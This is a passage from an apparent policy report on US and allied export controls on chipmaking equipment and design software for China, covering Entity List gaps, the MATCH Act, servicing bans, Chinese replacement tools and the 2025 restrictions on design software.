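The Entity List lets the US government severely restrict sales to a named company without affecting others, but related companies that are not listed can still buy equipment. Patel and colleagues traced a network of chip companies that Huawei controls, many of them not on the list. One of these, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips, and was free to buy nearly all the Western equipment that PXW could not. A new fab belonging to another unlisted company,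 Shenzhen Pensun, stood next to a SMIC plant. They estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

A listing may also restrict less than it appears to. When the United States listed SMIC in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Hardly any machine except an EUV scanner fits that description, and American companies do not make EUV scanners. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, granted to SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. According to CSIS, the reviewers were following the rule as written. Nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced plants failed after August 2021, but SMIC had already been buying in bulk for months.

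The EUV ban covers all of China and has held for seven years. Because it depends only on where the machine is going, a buyer can't get around it by setting up a new company or promising to make simple chips. A country-wide ban on immersion scanners would also stop Chinese fabs from expanding their output of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which is why governments have avoided one. The American Enterprise Institute concedes that buyers could evade such a ban by importing restricted components through other countries and assembling them, but considers this much harder than buying a finished scanner.

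Where a machine is made matters under any of these options. According to Patel and colleagues, in October 2024 the American toolmaker Lam Research could not ship an etching chamber for 2-nanometre transistors to China from its American factories. It could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese fab from its plant in Malaysia, as long as no American took part. Two months later, BIS widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover more equipment made abroad.

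The American Enterprise Institute recommends combining a performance threshold with a country-wide presumption of denial. Patel and colleagues, focusing on enforcement, similarly argue that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because nobody can control how a machine is used once it is there. The record supports them on this point. Controls by declared generation and by company both failed because officials lost sight of equipment after delivery. A threshold with no exception for the buyer's purpose would not require officials to track the equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would take this approach to immersion scanners.

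### How many wafers 90 machines could print

The argument for tightening controls relies heavily on a calculation by the American Enterprise Institute. ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales that year, so the institute estimates that they acquired about 90. Most were models that print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Running nonstop for a year at 275 wafers an hour, one machine could make 2.4 million passes (exposures of a whole wafer), and 90 machines could make 216 million.

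A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion scanner has to repeat the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. The institute concludes from this that the 90 machines could support "several million" wafers a year, which is consistent with dividing 216 million passes by 80 to get 2.7 million.

Several inputs could be wrong. The 70 percent is a share of sales, and applying it to the number of machines assumes that Chinese buyers bought the same mix of machines as everyone else. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says only that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, which supports a safer, slightly lower estimate of at least 65. No scanner runs at its rated speed every hour of the year. If the repeated exposures come on top of the 80 steps, a wafer could need as many as 116 passes. But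 fabs can print the coarser layers on cheaper dry scanners, which would reduce the immersion passes to perhaps 40.

The table below varies these assumptions for 90 machines. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, so a yield of 20 percent gives 16 good dies per wafer and a yield of 50 percent gives 40.

| Share of theoretical maximum | Immersion passes per wafer | Share of machines on 7 nm | Wafers a year | Good dies, 20% yield | Good dies, 50% yield |
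|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | All | 2.7 million | 43 million | 108 million |
| 60% | 40 | All | 3.2 million | 52 million | 130 million |
| 60% | 80 | All | 1.6 million | 26 million | 65 million |
| 60% | 116 | All | 1.1 million | 18 million | 45 million |
| 60% | 116 | A quarter | 0.28 million | 4.5 million | 11 million |

Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, and even the bottom row is nearly three times that. At a 20 percent yield, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers to meet the target. Processing them would take about eight scanners, assuming 116 passes per wafer and 60 percent of the theoretical maximum throughput. China already has several hundred DUV machines, so the institute is right that a shortage of scanners will not stop Huawei from meeting the target.

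The estimate is much less useful as a forecast. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month. That is fewer than 240,000 a year, close to the bottom row. Most of the scanners were presumably printing older chips, and a 7-nanometre line also needs dozens of other kinds of machine and engineers who can run them. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce in China.

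A ban on new immersion scanners would have little effect on how many AI chips China makes this year, but it could greatly reduce the number it makes in 2030. The same Nikkei report gives a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. On the cautious assumptions above (116 passes at 60 percent), that would occupy about 97 immersion scanners, slightly more than Chinese companies bought in 2024. A further 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, which some of Nikkei's sources mentioned, would take another 480 or so.

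### What the controls have achieved

The EUV ban has set Chinese chipmaking back several years. In 2018 Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the processors for both. ASML was then ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with imec, a Belgian research centre, according to CSIS's industry sources. In late 2025 SMIC's best process was several generations behind TSMC's, and TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips. The older process makes Huawei's processors slower and less efficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power processor core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

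SMIC's chips are also expensive to make. The American Enterprise Institute cites a 2025 report that SMIC's 5-nanometre process would cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on 7-nanometre phone chips at about 50 percent in 2023, whereas TSMC had reached 76 percent by 2017, before it introduced EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives the most recent figure for AI chips, a yield of about 20 percent for the Chinese designer Cambricon. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, which lowers their yield, so this figure does not mean that SMIC has got worse. Production has continued despite the high costs because the Chinese state is willing to subsidise it.

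Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by a factor of two or more. In 2023 it could process about 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nanometres and below, and used a third of that for 7-nanometre chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Nikkei's figure is fewer than 20,000 for the whole country. A UBS estimate in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* also suggests a lower figure, with 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all Chinese production at 28 nanometres and below. The queues for SMIC's capacity support the lower estimates too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese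 AI chips than design skill. The lower figures seem more likely for early 2026, although part of the gap may arise because some estimates count the wafers SMIC could process and others count the wafers it did process.

The controls have been least successful at preventing stockpiling, because governments announced them long before they took effect. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement in January 2023, but Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September. The Dutch government also let ASML make deliveries that were already licensed until the end of the year. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Equipment makers told CSIS they called this "non-market demand", meaning that the customers were not buying for profit.

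Buying continued into 2024 because the Dutch government did not extend its controls to more of the immersion range, or to measurement and inspection tools, until that September. The 70 percent share of ASML's immersion sales is a 2024 figure from CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). ASML's sales to China that year were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue. Scanners last for many years, so these purchases will add to Chinese output well after 2026. A drafter who wants to prevent such buying has to make a rule effective on announcement, as BIS did with its is-informed letters, or get allied governments to act on the same date.

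### Signs that an equipment control is failing

Equipment purchases give the earliest warning. ASML publishes its sales by region and type of machine, which officials can compare with the number of older chips a country sells. A country that buys most of the world's immersion scanners without matching growth in 28-nanometre chips is either stockpiling or making something else. New customers that suddenly buy a lot of equipment are another sign. Huawei's network went from buying almost no foreign equipment to being the world's fourth-largest buyer within two years, and Patel and colleagues found its suspicious buildings in satellite photographs. Orders for upgraded wafer stages and optics from companies that own older scanners deserve the same attention.

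Finished chips provide better evidence, but it arrives late. SMIC may have been selling 7-nanometre chips, made on machines it had bought even earlier, for a year before outsiders noticed in July 2022. An official reading a teardown should pay more attention to the size of the AI dies than to the finest pitch, which SMIC can always improve by adding steps. If Huawei went back to dies of 665 square millimetres made at SMIC, that would suggest SMIC had reduced its defects considerably.

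The number of companies that can use the process also matters. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, at the government's direction. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs, whose ownership is unclear. Restrictions on SMIC alone would not cover output from Hua Hong or the Huawei fabs.

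SMIC's financial results are a poor guide to its 7-nanometre output, because demand for older chips could produce results this good without any increase in 7-nanometre wafers. SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, attributes the better-than-expected result to power-management, memory and controller chips that go into AI systems. SMIC's fabs were 93.7 percent full in the previous quarter, and TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) also points to demand for older chips that support AI processors.

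## Keeping equipment controls in force: allies, servicing and home-built replacements

Chinese fabs already own several hundred DUV machines, and they can keep using them after a ban on new sales for as long as someone supplies the parts, software and engineers to maintain them. Governments that want an equipment control to last have to decide whether their firms may service machines already sold, and they have to hold allied suppliers to the same rules. Meanwhile, Chinese toolmakers are developing replacements.

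### Why an installed machine still needs its maker

The excimer laser that supplies an immersion scanner's light wears out, and an ASML engineer then replaces it with one from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. Deposition and etching machines use up gases and parts. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of deposition and etching machines, keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. Calibration matters most for multi-patterning, which tolerates very little drift.

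Experts disagree about how quickly a servicing ban would work. Some told ChinaTalk that the restricted machines would all be inoperable within a year, but ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their field engineers in China, often through Chinese subcontractors, and the engineers would still be there after the companies left. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, though Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might supply light sources, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many other components.

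American toolmakers have already stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs, so there is some evidence of how those fabs cope without them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had developed electrostatic chucks, the parts that hold a wafer in place, to replace worn ones in machines that Lam Research could no longer service. Chinese fabs therefore seem able to survive a servicing ban on etching machines. But no Chinese company has shown that it can keep a fleet of ASML scanners running accurately enough for multi-patterning.

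The outcome in the earlier invented example depends heavily on the rate of decay. Suppose the chip ban and the equipment control are both in force, and a servicing ban starts to cut domestic chip output in year 3, once the fabs run out of spare parts.

| Yearly fall in domestic chip output from year 3 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no servicing ban) | 151 | 155 | 158 |
| 5 percent | 150 | 152 | 153 |
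| 25 percent | 146 | 142 | 136 |
| Output stops completely | 131 | 119 | 109 |

The totals are the country's compute in thousands of H100-equivalents. A servicing ban removes only 3 percent of the total by year 5 if local engineers cope well, but 31 percent if the fabs stop. It is the only equipment control that can reduce the country's existing output, but its value depends on how fast output falls without servicing, and nobody has measured that rate for scanners.

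### A sale that nobody could undo

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair is the best-known case of a government discovering a prohibited sale too late. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the companies described the machines on their export papers as simpler models. The Soviets installed them at a shipyard in Leningrad to make submarine propellers with smoother blades, which make less noise.

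An employee of the trading company that arranged the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it and accepted its denial, and the affair became public only in 1987. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, but these penalties did not get the machines back.

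It is less clear how much harm the machines did. American officials blamed them for quieter Soviet submarines, but the US Navy had noticed the submarines getting quieter before the machines could have made much difference. Norwegian investigators also found that other Western firms had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools in earlier years. Losing service also matters less for a milling machine than for a scanner. A shipyard needs only a few propellers and can keep using them if the machine later fails, while a fab needs its scanners to work accurately every day. The sale of a scanner is therefore partly reversible if the governments concerned agree to withdraw service.

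### Where American, Dutch and Japanese rules differ

American firms such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service equipment at Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have not agreed to the same restriction. ChinaTalk reports that they let ASML and Tokyo Electron service equipment at these fabs, even machines that the companies could no longer sell to them.

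The United States restricts parts going to both Chinese toolmakers and advanced fabs, while the Dutch and Japanese controls concentrate on listed types of complete machine. Japan's list has covered 23 types of equipment since July 2023. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China has exploited these differences to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools (Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*).

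For less advanced tools, the main gap in controls is older immersion scanners. According to Ball's testimony, the Dutch government licenses some sales of the NXT:1980i to fabs that promise to make mature chips. The United States makes no such scanners, and since December 2024 it has exempted Dutch and Japanese exporters from the wider Foreign Direct Product Rule. That exemption gave up the easiest way for it to stop these sales on its own.

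### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

A bill before Congress would close these gaps. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Its main provisions when introduced were as follows.

- **Country-wide ban.** Exporters would need a licence, which the government would refuse, to send certain equipment anywhere in China. The list included every immersion DUV scanner, whatever its performance, and machines for cryogenic etching and cobalt deposition. Fabs in China that foreign companies already owned and ran would be exempt.
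- **Named firms.** A stricter rule would bar almost any item with American technology in it from going to advanced Chinese fabs, or to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker. It would also cover their affiliates and joint-venture partners.
- **Servicing.** The ban would include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process, as well as repairs.
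- **150 days for allies.** American officials would have 150 days to persuade the governments of other supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls, and could extend this once by 90 days.
- **Extraterritorial fallback.** If a government did not comply, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports. It could do this directly, or by restricting the use of American components inside the machines.

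The fallback would cover almost every modern machine, because the bill counts a foreign machine as subject to American law if it contains any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American tools. If an allied government adopted matching rules, American officials could lift the fallback for that country, but they would have to restore it within 60 days of finding that the government had materially weakened its controls.

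ChinaTalk says the bill would make American controls nearly permanent, since no president could relax them alone. But the House text would expire five years after enactment, which may be before China can build its own EUV machines. In that case, Congress would have to renew the law while the controls still mattered.

### What the House committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. Baumgartner had prepared a replacement text for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives allies more time and is narrower in several places.

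| Provision | As introduced | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs, under the fallback | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Named firms | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese toolmakers, with affiliates and partners | Chinese toolmakers, and SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if American rules already restricted them on 1 January 2026 |
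| Immersion scanners | All of them, by name | Scanners that meet the terms of existing control list entries |

The change to the named firms matters because SMIC is passing its 7-nanometre process to Hua Hong. A Hua Hong fab that makes advanced chips would still face the stricter rule, but the company's older fabs would not. This brings back the problem of equipment and wafers moving between restricted and unrestricted buildings, at least for tools that the country-wide ban does not cover. The replacement also drops the wording on affiliates that would have covered many of the companies in Huawei's network.

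The replacement text is unclear on servicing. Its operative clause requires only a licence, but a later clause on reporting to Congress is written as if officials will judge servicing applications under the same presumption of denial as sales. A drafter who wants a servicing ban should put that presumption in the operative clause.

The replacement text is stronger on parts. It directs officials to consider whether to list deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers, optics and electrostatic chucks as chokepoints in their own right. ChinaTalk thought the bill was too vague to settle whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers after ASML's engineers had left, a question that listing the lasers would resolve.

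Both versions leave time for stockpiling. The replacement requires officials to take steps against stockpiling only if they want the 60-day extension, and it does not stop deliveries during the first 240 days. In 2023 a similar gap between agreement and enforcement led to a surge in Chinese imports. If ASML shipped immersion scanners to China at the 2024 rate of about 90 a year, 59 would arrive in 240 days. On the cautious assumptions in the previous section, these could print about 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. Fewer would probably arrive, because ASML is selling less to China now, but an immediate licence requirement would remove the risk.

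### Objections and replies

The Dutch government mainly objects that each country should control its own exports. It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). It also cited the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). China accounts for about a fifth of the company's sales this year. Members of the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in early December, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

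ASML similarly argues that a forced cutoff would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to the Chinese news report *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but this does not make it wrong.

Supporters of the bill reply that diplomacy has had enough time to work. Washington imposed stricter rules on its own companies, expecting allies to follow, and competitors have since earned money from servicing that American toolmakers are not allowed to do. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to make competition fairer. In the same release, Saif Khan, a former technology director at the National Security Council, says that the gaps could undermine the controls in the long term.

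ChinaTalk compares the fallback with the Reagan administration's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to carry on, and the administration gave up within months. ChinaTalk calls the comparison weak because talks with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on for years, both governments have in effect accepted some American jurisdiction over chip equipment, and the bill threatens particular companies rather than national security. These distinctions are fair, but a servicing ban still needs ASML's daily cooperation, and a Dutch government that considers the rule illegitimate has little reason to police it.

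### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July it was due to go into the Senate's version with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three.

House and Senate leaders later agreed to include them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. But the MATCH Act may still be left out. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego calls it too broad and says it could be delayed until 2027 if Congress cannot amend it in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). The Dutch trade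 minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington to try to block it.

The final version's deadline for allies is also uncertain. In late November, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) still gave it as 150 days rather than 240.

### How close the Chinese replacements are

Industry estimates from early 2026 put the overall domestic share of China's equipment purchases at about 35 percent in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier, but Chinese toolmakers have progressed at very different speeds.

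| Tool | Position of Chinese suppliers | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | About half of Chinese demand | Japanese firms |
| Etching | Above 40 percent; Naura was testing machines on SMIC's 7-nanometre line in late 2025 | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | Above 40 percent, less in the most demanding steps | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
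| Measurement and inspection | Single digits by most estimates | KLA |
| Immersion DUV lithography | A machine on trial at SMIC in 2025 | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV lithography | A prototype that had made no working chips by late 2025 | ASML |

ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, although they may be slower and their makers could not quickly replace a whole fleet of Tokyo Electron machines. Withholding these tools therefore delays China less each year. Measurement and inspection tools get less attention, but fabs need them to find defects and raise yields, and the Chinese share is still small.

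Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on scanners since 2002, and for years the best machine it sold was suitable only for 90-nanometre chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The scanner was designed for 28-nanometre chips, but SMIC hoped to make 7-nanometre chips with it by multi-patterning. Most of the scanner's parts were Chinese, but some came from abroad, so the MATCH Act's restrictions on components for Chinese toolmakers could matter as much as its ban on scanners.

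Before a scanner can move from trial to production, a fab has to show that it can hold its alignment over thousands of wafers, and the toolmaker then has to build the machine in quantity. ASML took years to do both, even with an established set of suppliers.

The EUV project is more ambitious. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made working chips. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines and bought others on second-hand markets. It had particular trouble with the precise optics, which ASML gets from Zeiss of Germany.

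| Forecast | Who made it and when |
|---|---|
| Domestic immersion scanner in production in 2027 at the earliest | People familiar with SMIC's trial, September 2025 |
| Working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 | Chinese government target, reported December 2025 |
| Working chips from the EUV prototype around 2030 | People close to the project, December 2025 |
| A fully domestic 7-nanometre equipment line, among the priorities for 2030 | China's 15th Five-Year Plan, as The Next Web reports |
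| EUV technology only after "many, many years" | Christophe Fouquet, head of ASML, April 2025 |

These forecasts do not all predict the same milestone. A prototype that prints a working chip in 2030 could still be years from printing chips cheaply. ASML showed its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use its machines in mass production until 2019. A Chinese team knows that the design works and has old machines to study, so it will probably need less than thirteen years. Even so, the forecasts support planning on EUV controls holding into the 2030s, while a control on etching machines may not last that long.

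### Did the controls cause the replacement effort?

ASML's warning assumes that Chinese companies build their own tools because foreign ones are unavailable, and good evidence supports this. A former Naura employee told Reuters that fabs such as SMIC had preferred American equipment and given Chinese suppliers few chances until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. Since then Beijing has told chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* describes a 50 percent requirement. According to Reuters, officials apply it when a company asks to add capacity, and relax it for advanced lines where no Chinese tool is ready.

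Supporters of controls answer that China wanted to build these industries long before the controls existed. It began a national programme for chipmaking equipment in 2008 and set up a state investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 set targets for replacing foreign technology. The United States did not restrict exports of advanced equipment to the whole of China until October 2022. Supporters therefore argue that lifting the controls would give China better machines without slowing its programme.

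The two accounts are more compatible than their advocates suggest. State money created the toolmakers, and the controls gave them customers. A toolmaker improves its machines by running them in a working fab and fixing what goes wrong, so SMIC's willingness to try Naura's equipment may have helped Naura more than another subsidy would have.

Measuring how much the controls sped up replacement would require a comparison like the one Liu and colleagues made for the 2007 rule. A researcher could track the Chinese share of each type of machine before and after governments restricted it, and compare the change with that for unrestricted types. If the share rose faster for restricted machines than for unrestricted ones of similar difficulty, the controls hastened replacement; if it rose at the same rate, Beijing's programme was the main cause. The 50 percent requirement complicates the comparison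 because it also covers unrestricted tools. Chinese fabs may also replace unrestricted machines because they expect a future ban.

Purchases also help show whether Chinese tools can replace foreign ones. If a fab chooses a Chinese machine over an ASML or Tokyo Electron one that it could legally buy at the same price, it no longer needs the foreign supplier, and a control on that tool no longer achieves much. The heavy buying of foreign immersion scanners in 2023 and 2024 suggests that fabs still treated Chinese lithography tools as a fallback.

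## Restricting chip design software and training frameworks

A scanner loses its accuracy without parts and engineers, but a program that works today will still work in five years on the same computer. Software is also easy to copy. A government that restricts it therefore relies mostly on what the vendor supplies after the sale, such as licence keys, updates and technical support. Vendors of chip design software supply all of these, but most training frameworks have no vendor and are free to download.

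### From a circuit description to a factory-ready layout

Chip engineers begin by writing code that describes what each block of circuitry should do on every tick of the chip's clock. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) outlines the usual route from that code to a file a fab can use. In slightly more detail, the software works through these steps:

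1. Logic synthesis turns the code into a network of simple circuits, such as logic gates and cells that store a single bit.
2. Placement and routing gives each circuit a position on the silicon, draws the wires between them and distributes the clock signal.
3. Extraction and timing analysis calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires and checks that every signal arrives on time.
4. Verification checks that power reaches all parts of the chip and that the layout obeys the fab's rules.
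5. The software writes the layout in a standard format, GDSII, from which the fab has its masks made.

An AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, so nobody could design one by hand. Design software also needs information from the fab. Each fab gives its customers a process design kit, which contains the electrical behaviour of its transistors and rules such as the smallest gap it allows between wires. A kit for SMIC's 7-nanometre process can't be used to design a chip for TSMC to make. Fabs and software vendors test their kits and tools together, so a new manufacturing process often requires a new version of the software.

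### How the vendor keeps a hold on its customers

Customers usually install design software on their own computers and rent it for a fixed term. A licence key unlocks the program and stops working when the term ends. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed a possible gap by putting a key, including a renewal key, under the same control as the software it unlocks. The lawyers Galbraith and Weinberg point out in *U.S. Export Controls On Software License Keys* (2025) that a renewal may need an export licence even if the original sale did not, for example because BIS has since put the customer on the Entity List.

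A ban on sales therefore affects a customer in stages. Patches and technical support stop at once. The next problem comes when a fab releases a process kit that the customer's old software cannot read, and another comes when its license key expires. A customer with a two-year key and a stable process can finish its current chip and perhaps start another.

A customer who cracks the licence key can keep using the design software after the licence expires. In 2019 Synopsys sued InnoGrit, a chip start-up with offices in California and Shanghai, over counterfeit keys. A large company with foreign sales risks such lawsuits, but a company that the United States has already cut off has much less to lose. A cracked copy still gets no updates, so it becomes less useful as manufacturing advances. But SMIC has been making 7-nanometre chips for more than four years, so old software can remain useful for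 a long time in China.

### A narrower control, on the next transistor

The United States first restricted design software for the whole of China in 2022, and only software for gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel completely, while in the fin transistors that SMIC makes it touches the channel on three sides. Surrounding the channel reduces leakage and allows smaller features, and BIS describes the gate-all-around design as key to processes at 3 nanometres and below. In December 2021, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control software for this design, and the American rule took effect in October 2022.

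The rule covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, if it takes a design from code to layout or optimises power or timing. BIS acknowledged that it can be difficult to decide which software is "specially designed" for these chips, because vendors sell software in modules that handle several types of transistor. BIS asked the industry which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around designs.

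No Chinese fab was making gate-all-around chips in volume when the rule took effect, and SMIC's most advanced process still uses the older fin design. The control has therefore done little to limit Chinese chip output so far. Its value is that Chinese designers will not have built up years of legitimate copies of the software by the time a Chinese fab is ready for the new transistor. Governments announced their equipment controls too late, after SMIC had bought the machines.

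In December 2024 BIS added an end-use rule that, according to the law firm Thompson Hine, covers design software for advanced chips and software that lets less advanced machines make them. The rule applies only if the exporter knows that a chip is advanced and that a fab in China or another restricted destination will make it. It therefore relies on the buyer's word, the same dependence that weakened the equipment controls.

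### Six weeks in 2025

BIS imposed the broadest restriction by letter. It wrote to Cadence on 23 May 2025, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks, and to Siemens the same day. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). The three firms needed a licence to supply design software if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user in any country. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) calls this a novel use of the is-informed letter, which had usually named particular customers. Smaller vendors that received no letter could continue to sell.

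Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for chip design software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Caixin Global (2025) puts that market at about $3.75 billion in 2024. By 29 May, customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, the Siemens program that checks chip layouts against a fab's rules. Synopsys then halted sales and new orders in China. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the halt also covered the Chinese offices of global companies, and that Synopsys cut off its online support portal for everyone in the country.

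Synopsys resumed some sales in China in June. DIGITIMES reports that it sold existing customers ready-made circuit designs and hardware for testing chips, but not its core design programs. It could not take on new customers, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Copies already installed in China kept working, but the vendors could not patch them.

BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, 40 days after the first ones. Synopsys (2025) said it was working to restore access, and Siemens' *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) reported the next day that it had already done so. BIS had justified the restriction by the risk of military use, which was no lower in July than in May. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) better explains the ban as a way to put pressure on Beijing, which the United States thought was delaying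 approvals for rare-earth exports in breach of the spirit of a trade truce reached in Geneva. Trade talks in London in early June did not immediately end the ban. On 27 June, China's commerce ministry published the terms of a deal in which the United States would cancel restrictions and China would review export applications (Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025)).

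### What six weeks can and cannot show

The episode shows how fast a government can restrict chip design software. BIS stopped most new sales to China within days, without publishing a rule, and a German company complied along with the two American ones. Restricting Dutch lithography scanners, by contrast, took years of negotiation.

It is also reasonable evidence that the threat was useful in bargaining, though the deal also covered other disputes and nobody can say how much the software contributed to China's concession. President Trump threatened a complete ban on "critical software" that autumn, after China expanded its own export controls, and the two governments again reached a truce (Tom's Hardware (2025)).

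The effect on Chinese chip design is much harder to judge. Synopsys told investors in September 2025 that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new chip projects in China, but this was one of three reasons it gave for a disappointing quarter. Reuters reported that another was trouble at a major foundry customer. Synopsys shares fell by nearly 18.5 percent after the announcement. By August 2026 its business in ready-made circuit designs, the part that had disappointed, was growing again (Synopsys (2026)). The ban appears to have delayed orders more than it eliminated them.

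Six weeks was too short to force anyone to manage without the software, because most customers still had working license keys and a chip takes about a year or longer to design. Researchers cannot separate the ban's effect from everything else that happened that summer, because no comparable group of Chinese designers kept full access. The timing was also bad for a government that wanted to apply lasting pressure, since the vendors lost sales immediately while their customers would have felt the worst effects a year or more later.

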